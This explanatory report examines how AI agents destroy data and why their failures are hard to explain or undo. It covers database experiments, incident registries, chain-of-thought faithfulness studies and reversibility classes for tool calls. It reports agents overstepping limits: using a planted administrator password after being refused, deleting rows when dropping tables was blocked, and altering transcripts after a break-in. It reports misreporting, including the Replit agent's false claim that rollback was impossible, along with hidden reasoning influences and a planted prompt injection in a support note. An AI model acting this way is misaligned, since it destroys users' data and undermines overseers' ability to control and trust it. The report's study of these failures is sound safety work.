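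The researchers then repeated the test with the minimum backup that each engine's makers recommend, and permanent loss fell to zero on all four. This mainly confirms that the backup instructions work, because the script made its mistakes straight after the backup, when there was no newer business data to lose. A retailer that restored last night's copy of a SQLite file would lose today's stock changes. On MySQL and MariaDB, restoring the data did not remove an administrator account that one of the mistakes had created.

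Limits on commands gave patchier protection. Following each vendor's advice, the researchers applied least privilege, the rule that an actor gets only the permissions its task needs. This stopped every attempt to drop a table but only a quarter of the mass deletions and none of the mass updates, because the script still had permission to change rows. A filter that blocked dangerous-looking commands stopped half of the mass deletions and all of the mass updates, but the same people wrote the filter and the mistakes in the same week. Neither measure stopped a clean-up meant for staging from running on production, because the script was allowed to give every command involved.

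### The same question with live agents

In the larger part of the experiment, AI agents worked on the shop's data in nine database engines. The agents ran on six small models that anyone can download, with 4 billion to 35 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). Most tasks contained a hazard that the prompt did not mention. In one task, the agent had to clear junk out of staging and might confuse staging with production. In another, it was told that the disk was 95% full and had to free up space. In a third, it had to summarize support notes, one of which contained instructions for AI assistants to delete all cancelled orders and keep quiet about it.

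This part had 9,468 trials. In the main comparison, four of the models did 12 tasks in three wordings, three times each, which gives 432 trials for each combination of engine and permission set-up. None of these trials had a prepared backup. The table shows the percentage that ended in permanent loss. The last two columns leave out trials in which the agent destroyed only a spare copy of the orders table.

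| Engine | Any loss, default permissions | Any loss, least privilege | Original records lost, default permissions | Original records lost, least privilege |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cassandra | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.2 |
| ClickHouse | 3.9 | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 |
| MongoDB | 6.9 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| OpenSearch | 10.9 | 3.7 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Kafka | 11.3 | 0 | 3.2 | 0 |
| Valkey | 13.2 | 0.2 | 11.1 | 0 |
| PostgreSQL | 13.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
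| MySQL | 15.3 | 6.9 | 7.2 | 6.7 |
| SQLite | 15.5 | not applicable | about 6 | not applicable |

Agents destroyed marked records on Cassandra in 62 of the 432 default trials, a higher rate than on most other engines. But Cassandra takes a snapshot before it drops or empties a table, and those snapshots reversed every loss. ClickHouse keeps a dropped table for eight minutes, which cut its losses from 68 trials to 17. The researchers tested recovery within seconds of each mistake, so a company that noticed after ten minutes would have done worse on ClickHouse. They added the recovery test after seeing the first results and ran it by replaying the agents' commands.

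In 215 of the 392 default trials with a permanent loss, the agent destroyed only the spare copy of the orders. In most of these, it was following a prompt to remove everything except five named tables, which did not include the copy. In the others, it dropped the copy to free disk space. An agent asked to tidy up a database may therefore delete a backup stored there. If the refund agent's login can delete both the stock table and its backup, the retailer is only slightly better off than with one copy.

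Least privilege helped where it withheld the command that was causing the losses. On Valkey, most losses came from commands that empty a whole database, and removing the agent's permission to use them eliminated the loss of original records. On PostgreSQL and MySQL, the agents still needed permission to delete rows, so the loss of original records hardly changed. When the engine blocked an agent from emptying or dropping a table in the disk-space task, the agent sometimes deleted the table's rows instead, with much the same result, in 6 of 36 trials on PostgreSQL and 8 of 36 on MySQL.

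The damage can also depend on which database a connection opens in by default. In the Valkey trials, the researchers had put production data in database 0, where every Valkey connection starts, and staging data in database 1. The agents knew this, but in 23 trials they emptied the production database because they didn't switch to staging first. The same mistake would have failed on the SQL engines (which store data in tables, such as PostgreSQL), because connections there didn't open inside the production data.

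The choice of model mattered about as much as the choice of engine. With default permissions, the share of trials with permanent loss ranged from 3.0% to 16.8% across the four models and from 0% to 15.5% across the engines. The researchers had predicted that the engine would matter more for how often agents gave destructive commands. On their original measure, it mattered about four times as much, but that measure also counted deletions and updates that the task had asked for. In the four tasks without such requests, the rate of destructive commands varied about as much across models as across engines.

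Some agents also searched for a stronger credential, as the PocketOS agent had. The researchers had left an administrator's password in an ordinary table. Under least privilege, the agents saw it in 106 of 4,032 trials and used it in 24, usually after the engine had refused a command. In 18 of those 24 trials, they used it to change the table structure as the task had requested. Two uses ended in permanent loss. Permissions on the agent's own login could not prevent this, because the engine could not distinguish an agent using the administrator's password from the administrator.

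The experiment used models far weaker than the one that deleted PocketOS's data, and the researchers warn against treating the results as a ranking of databases or models. The 432 trials per engine covered only 12 tasks, and the agents behaved much the same way each time they repeated one, so the trials provide less information than 432 independent ones would. Allowing for this, MySQL's 15.3% could be anywhere from about 7% to 25%. The team makes a database tool, and it did not report a planned human check of its automatic scoring.

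Bigger models may not solve the problem. A stronger model would make fewer clumsy errors but would also be better at finding a forgotten password. With default permissions and one run of each task, permanent loss was 12.0% for a model with 4 billion parameters, 10.8% with 9 billion and 12.7% with 35 billion. Kaya and colleagues also cite SABER, a test of coding agents in which every model took harmful actions in more than 54% of cases, with little change between 9 billion and 397 billion parameters.

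### Reports of lost files

Most people who use AI agents at work give them access to files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of what can go wrong, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Most are complaints that users filed on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Of the 290 reports, 158 described incidents with confirmed harm, 49 described exploits in which someone had demonstrated a working attack, and 83 described a weakness without a demonstrated effect. An AI agent labelled the reports, and the researchers checked its work.

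Among the 207 incidents and exploits, overwriting was slightly more common than deletion (44% against 39%), and the rest were leaks of secrets. In 42% of cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent tried to delete a file named "~" and deleted the user's home folder instead, because "~" is also shorthand for that folder. Where the outcome was clear from the report, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable, including 23% in which the user lost everything affected. Another 29% took substantial work to repair, and 31% was easy to reverse.

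The causes resemble those at PocketOS. The model's behaviour was a factor in 168 of the 290 reports and the software around the model was a factor in 218, so at least 96 involved both. In 77 reports, limits on an agent's built-in tools did not apply to the command line, so an agent that could not use its delete tool could still run a delete command. Agents in the database experiment similarly deleted rows when they could not drop the table.

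The 40% figure comes from public reports, so it doesn't measure the chance that an agent's mistake will be permanent. Programmers seldom complain publicly about a file they restored in ten seconds, so the reports probably contain too many permanent losses. People also write reports early, sometimes before the data is recovered. Crane's Saturday post describes the loss of three months of data, but he had it back by Monday. The OECD incident monitor's entry, *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), has an AI-generated summary that lists "significant data loss" among the effects. However, the reports also miss files whose owners never notice they are gone.

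### Harm done and harm shown to be possible

Collections of incidents often mix damage that happened with damage that a researcher showed could happen. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) separates the two in 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. It counts harm as realised only if someone suffered a real consequence. That includes the Replit deletion but not a 2025 demonstration that a crafted email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak data, because nobody documented harm to a customer.

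A generative AI system itself took the action in 336 of the records, and 81 of those (24%) involved realised harm. That percentage depends mostly on who published the records. Across the whole registry, 87 of the 92 failures without an attacker caused realised harm, compared with 5 of the 285 records that came from research demonstrations or from people reporting a security flaw. If security researchers published twice as many demonstrations next year, the share of realised harm would fall even if agents did as much damage as before. Leaving out the ten largest sources raises that share among the 336 records from 24% to 40%.

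The same problem affects an otherwise useful comparison. Realised harm appears in 54% of the records about fully autonomous systems but only 8% of those about systems that need approval before they act. Kumar and colleagues rightly do not conclude from this that approval prevents harm. The registry has just two records of approval-gated systems failing or coming under attack in ordinary use, and nearly all its other records of these systems come from researchers looking for flaws.

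The registry is better as a guide to what organisations should test. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for AI agents. Every InjecAgent case involves an attacker, so a company that used only those cases would never have tested a situation like the one at PocketOS, where nobody meant any harm.

### The Swedish television edit

Some reported incidents may not involve an AI agent. On 14 October 2026, Örn's *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* relayed a claim by unnamed sources of the newspaper Aftonbladet that an AI agent had deleted a finished season of the Swedish reality show *The Challenge*. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed only a "technical breakdown". The next day, Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* covered the story in English, with the agent in the headline and TV4's denial in the text.

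TV4's investigation found that a person deleted the edit and no AI was involved, according to *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026). TV4's programme director blamed a failed backup for the loss. TV4 has an interest in how the story looks, and nobody has published the server's logs, but the only evidence for an AI agent is the word of anonymous sources. The case should stay out of any count of AI incidents unless better evidence appears. The loss would have been the same whoever deleted the edit. The producers had to cut the season again because the backup had failed, and they could do so because the raw footage survived. The extra work pushed the premiere into 2027.

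### Why there is no rate per action

Nobody can calculate from these reports how often an agent's actions cause serious damage, because nobody has counted the actions that went well. The database experiment has a known number of trials, but the researchers built most of the tasks around a trap, so its 15% figure for MySQL is not a guide to ordinary use.

The retailer can count its own agent's actions, but a clean record proves little about rare disasters. Suppose the refund agent handles 60,000 requests in its first 30 days without a catastrophic action. If the requests are independent, the retailer can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 in 60,000, or 1 in 20,000. At 2,000 requests a day, a rate just under that limit would still mean a catastrophe roughly every ten days. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one catastrophe a year, the retailer would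 need about three years without any, while keeping the same model, instructions and tools throughout.

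## Why is it hard to explain afterwards what went wrong?

After a mistake, an organisation needs to know what the system did, why it did it, and why the organisation let it. Suppose a customer returns one of three $30 shirts and the refund agent pays $90 instead of $30. The retailer can look up the payment in its accounts, but it may never learn why the model produced the figure 90. It can still find out why its payment system accepted a refund for three shirts when the warehouse had received one, because its own staff chose the settings that allowed it.

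After the PocketOS deletion, Crane could trace what had happened and Railway could change its API, but neither knew why the model had sent the request.

With older software such as Knight Capital's, engineers could usually read the code to find out why the system did what it did. A language model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand, so investigators have no faulty line of code to find. Many people therefore ask the agent for an explanation.

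### The agent's own account

When a user asks an agent why it did something, the software sends the model the conversation so far, ending with the question, and the model generates a likely continuation. It generated the mistake the same way. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026), a position paper on such self-explanations, argues that the model has no separate information about how that process ran. It does have the transcript, and when a transcript contains a deletion followed by an angry question, an apology that gives a motive is a likely continuation. The PocketOS agent's "confession" that it had guessed instead of checking is an example.

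*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) compares models' explanations of their own behaviour to confabulation, in which patients with certain brain injuries sincerely give false reasons for what they did. It also cites Nisbett and Wilson's 1977 finding that healthy people invent reasons for their choices. A clerk's explanation of a wrong refund therefore isn't fully reliable either, but the clerk remembers the day, while a model questioned in a new session has only the text that someone gives it.

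The Replit deletion of July 2025 shows how a false account can add to the damage. Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's agent when it deleted a database. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. When Lemkin questioned the agent, it said it had run commands without permission and had panicked when its queries came back empty. It called the deletion "a catastrophic failure on my part" and, at Lemkin's request, rated the severity on a 100-point scale.

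The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried one anyway. "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work," he posted on 19 July, as quoted in The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data, told fibs* (2025). The correct answer was probably in Replit's own documentation, which The Stack appears to quote as saying that a rollback includes "any database changes".

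Lemkin could check the agent's claim about the deletion, which was true, and its claim about the rollback, which was false. Nobody could check its claim about panic. An agent that admits a deletion can seem honest about everything else, and a user who believed this one might have spent weeks rebuilding data that was recoverable. Lemkin later told Fortune that, knowing what he now knew, he would have challenged the agent's statements.

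Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. He announced that Replit would automatically separate development and production databases, improve rollback, and add a planning mode in which the agent could discuss changes without making them. These measures address why Replit's product allowed the deletion, and they would be sensible whatever led the agent to do it.

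A perceptive explanation isn't a sign of good judgement, because a model can easily diagnose its mistake once it has been told the right answer. Lee (2026), in *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, asked six models to match three handwritten exam answers to their writers' ages and sexes, then told them the correct matches and asked them to explain their choices. DeepSeek V4 blamed its own stereotyping in 68 of 114 explanations. Before it was told, it had matched only 23% of the answers correctly, no better than guessing, while stating an average confidence of 88%. The study used just three texts, and Lee identified the admissions by searching for words such as "stereotype".

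Researchers disagree about whether models can access information about themselves that outside observers lack. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict its own behaviour and a second to predict the first model's behaviour from records of it. The first model's predictions were more accurate, which suggests that it had information that was not in the records. But when Song and colleagues compared models' answers about grammar with the probabilities the models gave to sentences, each model's answers matched its own probabilities no better than they matched other models' probabilities. The survey concludes that any such ability is "narrow, unreliable, and dependent on the experimental setup".

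An investigator can apply the logic of these experiments by giving the transcript to an unrelated model and asking it why the agent acted. If the unrelated model gives much the same explanation, the agent's own account probably adds nothing to the transcript. The investigator can also rephrase the question to the agent and check whether its answer changes, since *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that self-explanations can vary a great deal with the wording of the prompt. The same survey warns that training models to be helpful can also reward convincing stories. However, some models trained specifically to disclose hidden objectives now report them with high accuracy.

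### Does written reasoning show what drove an answer?

Many models write out their reasoning step by step, in a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Because this text comes before the mistake, it looks like better evidence than an explanation the model gives afterwards.

Researchers use planted hints to test whether a model's written reasoning mentions what influenced its answer. They ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that favours one answer, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

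Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published the best-known test of whether models acknowledge the hints they are given in 2025. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. It also describes a model that was given a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. Analysis of the model's internal activity indicated that it had worked backwards from 4, producing an intermediate value of 0.8 to reach it.

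The refund agent could go wrong in a similar way. Suppose a customer threatens to post a bad review, and the agent pays because of the threat but cites only the returns policy in its written reasoning. An auditor who reads that reasoning will find nothing wrong.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated the test on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of cases. A model's family and training method predicted its rate better than its size did. These rates are mostly higher than Anthropic's, but the two studies tested largely different models, so the difference isn't evidence that reasoning has become more honest over time. The results also depend on the grading method, and they spanned 12.9 percentage points when Young applied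 three methods to the same 10,276 cases.

Young's keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only about 28.6% of the final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though final answers may also omit acknowledgements just because they are short. Either way, a retailer that saves only the agent's closing message will lose most of them.

Whether a model acknowledges a hint can also depend on whether the hint is helpful or harmful. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An auditor might therefore see nearly all the misleading documents an agent relied on but almost none of the shortcuts that happened to work.

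*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research showing that a model's written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. It also cites work showing that models often keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. Most refund decisions are easy for a current model, so its reasoning about them may be less trustworthy. Asking for an explanation may also change the decision itself, as *From Plausible to Actionable* warns.

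*One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) summarises work by Chen and colleagues, who concluded that monitoring a model's reasoning can reveal undesired behaviour but can't rule it out. The same applies after an incident. If the refund agent's reasoning mentions the threat of a bad review, the retailer has a strong lead, but the threat may have caused the payment even if the reasoning doesn't mention it.

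### Looking inside the model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what went wrong from the model's activations, the numbers it computes while it works. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to translate those numbers into readable text. One language model writes a description of the activations, and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The researchers train the two together, so the description has to carry enough information for the second model to succeed. When Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations reflected a belief that it was being tested, though this didn't appear in its output.

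*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the training rewards a description for helping to reconstruct the model's activations, which doesn't make it a true account of why the model acted. The paper argues that readers made the same mistake with chains of thought when they assumed that text leading to right answers gave the reasons behind them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues anticipated part of this problem and checked their case studies with independent methods. An investigator should do the same and treat a translated activation as a lead.

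In December 2026, Anthropic's *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported that the team had shifted from trying to understand models completely to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult. Translating activations into text is going better, and Anthropic already uses such tools to monitor its live systems, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

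Investigators may soon need these tools more, because newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning less useful for monitoring than GPT-5.6 Sol's. But a retailer that rents a model over the internet normally can't see the activations that these tools read. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had audited, but Crane had only the agent's transcript and apology.

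### Finding the step that went wrong

Even when nobody can explain a model's choice, an investigator may still find the step where a long run went wrong. To help study this, Zhang and colleagues released Who&When in 2025, a collection of 184 failed runs by teams of AI agents. For each run, a person labelled the agent responsible and the decisive step, meaning the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

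In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) had Claude look for the earliest mistake that led to each failure in 88 of these runs and seven from another collection. In the 88 runs, Claude chose the same step as the human label 45% of the time and came within one step 59% of the time. On the longer runs, it came within one step only 45% of the time.

Some of this disagreement is about what counts as the cause. In 37 of the 88 runs, Claude chose an earlier step than the person did, usually because the plan already contained a wrong assumption and the step the person chose only acted on it. If the refund agent's plan is "refund the order" and the next step enters $90, one investigator may blame the plan and another the entry. Wang and colleagues did not have people label the same runs under their definition, so the 45% isn't a clean measure of accuracy.

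Mistakes tended to start early, typically 18% of the way through a run, and become visible much later. In another set of tests, one agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. An investigator who read only the last 50 turns would conclude that Alex was slow to answer.

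In 68 of the 95 runs, the log contained evidence against the agents' mistaken belief before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one case, an agent checking a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An investigator can still use such evidence if somebody kept the whole log.

The log also has to cover the software around the agents. Wang and colleagues found that in 26 of the 58 runs in one part of Who&When, the model provider's content filter had stopped the agent in charge. In 25 of those runs, the surrounding software printed a final answer that no agent had written. Human labelers blamed a different agent in 21 of the 25. The runs all came from question-answering and programming tests, and none of the 95 changed a system that other people relied on. Tracing mistakes in live business systems could therefore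 be easier or harder.

### What a usable record holds

An audit record is a stored account of what was done, on what inputs and with whose authority. For the refund agent, the retailer's own software should write one at the moment of each tool call that changes something. The record for the shirt refund might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Request and time | Request 20417, 3 March, 14:02:11 |
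| Inputs | Message: "One of the three shirts doesn't fit, so I've sent it back." Order: three shirts at $30, total $90. Warehouse scan: one shirt received |
| Model version | The provider's exact version name, with the settings in use |
| Instructions | Refund instructions, version 14 (full text saved) |
| Tool call and arguments | Issue refund; order 58213; amount $90.00 |
| Credential | Refund agent's payment key, which permits refunds up to the order total |
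| Approver | None. The head of customer service exempted refunds under $100 on 12 January |
| Prior state | Customer has paid $90 and received no refunds; 41 shirts in stock |
| Result | Payment accepted 14:02:12; email sent 14:02:15; stock now 42 |

The retailer can see from this record that it overpaid by $60 and why nothing stopped the payment. The key allowed a refund of the full total, the payment system didn't compare the amount with the warehouse scan, and a named manager had exempted small refunds from approval.

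The record rules out some explanations for the model's mistake but doesn't show which of the others is right. The agent had the warehouse scan, so missing information wasn't the cause. It may have misread the message, copied the wrong figure or followed an unclear sentence in version 14 of the instructions. If the agent wrote out its reasoning, the retailer should save that too, but label it as the model's output so that nobody later mistakes it for a finding.

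Public incident reports often lack these details. Kumar and colleagues left the agent's privilege level and the size of the financial loss out of their main analysis because too few of their sources gave them. Their registry marks missing facts as unknown, which is a good rule for the retailer too, because a blank approver field could mean either that the payment went through without approval or that the software failed to save a name.

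The retailer should also keep these records where the agent can't change them. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) describes what outside investigators found after AI agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Agents had altered parts of some transcripts, and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

### Storage, privacy and replay

Storage is cheap for an agent that mostly handles text. If each request takes up 100 kilobytes, the retailer's 2,000 daily requests add 200 megabytes a day, or 73 gigabytes a year, which fits on an ordinary laptop. The retailer needs to save each version of the instructions only once. Storage costs more for an agent that alters large databases, because the prior state of the data may be many times bigger than the request.

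Privacy is a harder problem, because customers explaining a return may mention an illness, a bereavement or a new address. A complete archive of their messages could harm them if it leaked, and curious employees could browse it. The retailer can leave out card numbers, restrict who may read the messages and delete them after a fixed period, while keeping the amounts and credentials for longer. But if it deletes messages after six months and discovers a mistake in the seventh, it may be unable to tell which early customers the mistake affected. Legal duties, such as the logging rules in the EU's AI Act, may also limit how much it can delete.

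The retailer may be unable to reproduce the error even with a complete record. Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same inputs can lead to a different tool call. The provider may also have withdrawn the model version that made the mistake. A replay also needs a dummy payment tool, or it may pay the customer again.

Suppose the agent makes the shirt mistake once in 1,000 attempts at the same request. The retailer could replay the request 100 times and have a 90% chance of never seeing the mistake. It would need about 3,000 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the mistake at least once.

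If the agent makes the mistake often, replaying the case can reveal more than the agent's own explanation. Suppose the agent refunds $90 in 30 of 100 replays with version 14 of the instructions, and in none of 100 after someone rewrites one unclear sentence. The retailer then has strong evidence that the sentence contributed to the error, and it knows what to fix, even though it still doesn't know what happened inside the model.

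### What affected people can demand

People affected by an automated decision may have their own right to an explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's summary of its ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (case C-203/22), describes how an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment rated the customer's credit as too weak. Dun & Bradstreet produced the assessment but did not itself refuse the contract. An Austrian court still found that it had broken the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, by failing to give the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved".

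Another Austrian court then asked what the company had to do in practice. The Court of Justice answered that the company must describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. It might be appropriate to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result. Handing over an algorithm is not enough, because most people couldn't use one to understand or challenge the decision.

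A company can't refuse just by calling the information a trade secret. It has to give the disputed material to a court or the supervisory authority, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) notes that on this point the Court followed the opinion of its Advocate General, who advises it on how to decide a case.

The words "actually applied" are a problem for any company that has a language model write its explanations. If the refund agent refuses a customer and the retailer asks it to explain why, its letter may be clear and polite but wrong. A better explanation would use the retailer's audit record to list the data the agent received and the policy it had to follow. The retailer can also replay the request several times with an earlier return date, to allow for chance, and tell the customer whether that date would have changed the outcome.

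The case concerned a credit score, so it doesn't settle whether such an answer would be enough for a language model whose inner workings the retailer can't describe. Refusing a $60 refund also may not affect a customer seriously enough for the right to apply, though the phone contract in that case was worth only €10 a month.

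## Which actions can be undone?

In automated planning, the branch of computer science that works out sequences of actions for reaching a goal, an action is reversible if some later sequence of actions restores the state that existed before it. *Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) studies a stricter version called uniform reversibility, in which the same sequence has to work from every starting state in a given set. If a[s] is the state that results from taking action a in state s, then a is uniformly reversible over a set of states S when there is a single sequence π such that π[a[s]] = s for every s in S where a is possible.

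Suppose the refund agent's stock tool adds one shirt to the count. Subtracting one reverses this whatever the count was, so the action is uniformly reversible. If the tool instead sets the count to 42, undoing this requires the old number, which the tool has overwritten. Whether an action is uniformly reversible also depends on S. If the state is only who holds the money, charging a customer again reverses a wrong refund for everyone whose card still works. But if S includes a customer who has closed the account, charging again no longer works across all of S.

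This definition ignores cost. *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions* (Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo, 2026) adds it, using the example of a shopping agent whose every action costs 1 except returning a shipped item, which costs 10. Adding an item to the cart never costs more than 1 to undo. Undoing an order that has shipped costs 12 if the recovery goes well, because the agent has to return the item, search again and put an item back in the cart. But the item may sell out just before it reaches the cart, which forces another search. This can happen any number of times, so the cost has no guaranteed maximum.

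Canonaco and colleagues suggest that an agent should ask a person before taking any action without an acceptable guaranteed maximum cost. Charging a customer again, like the shipped order, has no guaranteed maximum. It may cost the retailer a few cents in fees, but if the bank declines the charge, staff may spend hours writing letters.

### Restoring the exact earlier state

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for exact restoration: someone recorded the earlier state in full, the actor already has the authority to restore it without another person's help, and no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

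Whether an action can be undone depends on who is trying to undo it, so a good audit record isn't enough. The record of the shirt refund shows what the customer had paid, but the agent can't take the money back because its payment key only permits refunds. After the PocketOS deletion, Railway held a copy of the data and could restore it, while Crane could not.

The record needed to undo an action also has to exist before the action. *CoAgent* (2026), a design for coordinating several agents, gives the example of a command that deletes a database along with the information needed to undo the deletion. Its tools save that information immediately before they act.

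It can be hard to know whether an outsider has acted on a change. If the refund agent wrongly adds a returned shirt to the stock record and only staff can see the count, the retailer can correct the error. If the website displays the count, a shopper may already have bought a shirt that isn't in stock.

### Five classes of action

Waghmare and Sufi sort tool calls into five classes and suggest a policy for each.

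| Class | Meaning | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | The call changes nothing outside the agent | Act alone |
| R1, restorable | The call meets the three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify a person |
| R2, compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable equivalent at a limited, knowable cost | Ask first, or stay within a budget approved in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; the class also covers changes to access, credentials, availability or physical objects | Ask every time |
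| R4, irreversible | The call discloses something, destroys it for good or has another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act alone |

A tool call takes the class of its least reversible effect, and an unclassified tool counts as irreversible. The classes don't cover malfunctions, in which a tool does something other than what the agent asked.

Applied to the refund agent, they give this result:

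| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the message and look up the order | R0 | Neither changes anything |
| Decide | R0 | The decision has no effect until the agent calls a tool |
| Pay the refund | R2 or R3 | R2 if the retailer can charge the card again at a known cost; R3 if it has to ask the customer for the money |
| Email the customer | R4 | The retailer cannot make the customer unread it |
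| Update the stock record | R1, or R2 and above | R1 if the agent can write the old count back and only staff see it; higher if shoppers can act on it |

Under the suggested policy, the agent could pay out $60,000 a day within an approved budget but would need a person's permission for every email, most of which say only that a refund is on its way. Waghmare and Sufi allow a person to explicitly authorise an irreversible action, so the retailer might approve a fixed template once and let the agent fill in the amount.

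Other schemes classify the same two steps differently. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which describes a system for agents that operate ordinary apps, classifies a mistaken notification as compensable because a cancellation message can follow it. It classifies a completed financial settlement as irreversible. *CoAgent* treats both external mail and payments as impossible to reverse. *Revisable by Design* (2026) classifies an action as irreversible if compensation exists but costs too much.

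Much of this disagreement is about whether an undo has to restore the exact earlier state or only return the money.

### How reliable are the labels?

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools from 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to outside software. They labelled 333 as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. More than half of the 203 tools that change anything were therefore labelled irreversible. The researchers wrote these draft labels with AI help, and the counts don't reflect how often agents use each tool.

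Sufi then reviewed 150 of the tools, including every one labelled restorable or compensable, and rated all but two. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the draft label, 67 were less reversible and six were more reversible. Sufi confirmed 58 of the 68 labels at the two extremes (no effect and irreversible) but only 17 of the 80 in between, including just one of the 31 restorable labels. The 51% match rate understates agreement across the whole collection because the sample overrepresented these middle labels. Weighting each class by its actual share gives an estimate of about 74%.

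Neither percentage measures accuracy. Sufi, a coauthor of the study, approved 139 of the ratings in batches after an AI suggested them. In one suggestion, the AI overlooked a browser search tool's option to write to a file and rated the tool as having no effect. The researchers had planned to compare three people's ratings but did not.

Some of the disagreement comes from the definitions. If a tool changes a record and incidentally notifies somebody, Waghmare and Sufi classify it by the record change, while a reviewer who counts the notification will choose a higher class. Their classification software passed all 738 of their checks, but the expected answers came from the same rules the software follows. For the retailer, "restorable" is the label to check most carefully, because the policy lets an agent make restorable changes without asking and the reviewer almost never agreed with that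 label.

### The hints that tools already carry

MCP has a simpler labelling system. A tool's developer can attach hints about whether the tool only reads data, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call has any further effect, and whether it reaches outside systems. If the hints are missing, an application should assume the worst on all four.

The official Model Context Protocol reference defines a non-destructive tool as one that makes only additive updates, but an additive update may not be reversible. Paying a refund and sending an email both add something and delete nothing, so a developer could truthfully mark both as non-destructive.

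Waghmare and Sufi translated the hints into their five classes for the 481 tools where they could make the comparison. The result differed from their draft label for 118 tools, or about a quarter. The hints implied a less reversible class for 85 of these and a more reversible one for 33. No hint expresses compensation, so all 13 compensable tools were classed differently. For 61 tools, the difference changed whether the agent would have to ask a person. It would have to ask only under the hints for 41 of these, and only under the draft labels for the other 20. Some of the differences may be mistakes in the draft labels.

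In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) found that 58.8% of 2,766 tools had no hints. The tools came from 195 servers, which were the ones Afsar could start out of 400 locally installed servers drawn at random from the official registry. Developers usually added hints to all of a server's tools (72 servers) or to none of them (122 servers).

Applications also make little use of the hints that exist. In March 2026 the Model Context Protocol (2026) team said the hints were most often used to trigger confirmation prompts. But marking a tool as destructive made no difference in 39 of the 41 open-source programs whose source code Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced in *When Neither Side Confirms*. These programs, which connect models to MCP tools, either asked the user to confirm anyway or ignored the hint. Yao and colleagues also estimate that 70% of destructive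 tools have neither a destructive hint nor their own confirmation step, though their sample is consistent with 43% to 88%.

A hint can also be false. The Model Context Protocol team acknowledges that a server could mark a tool as read-only and use it to delete files, and recommends using other measures, such as network controls, for firm guarantees. The retailer can trust hints on tools that its own developers wrote, but it still has to check that its agent software acts on the hints.

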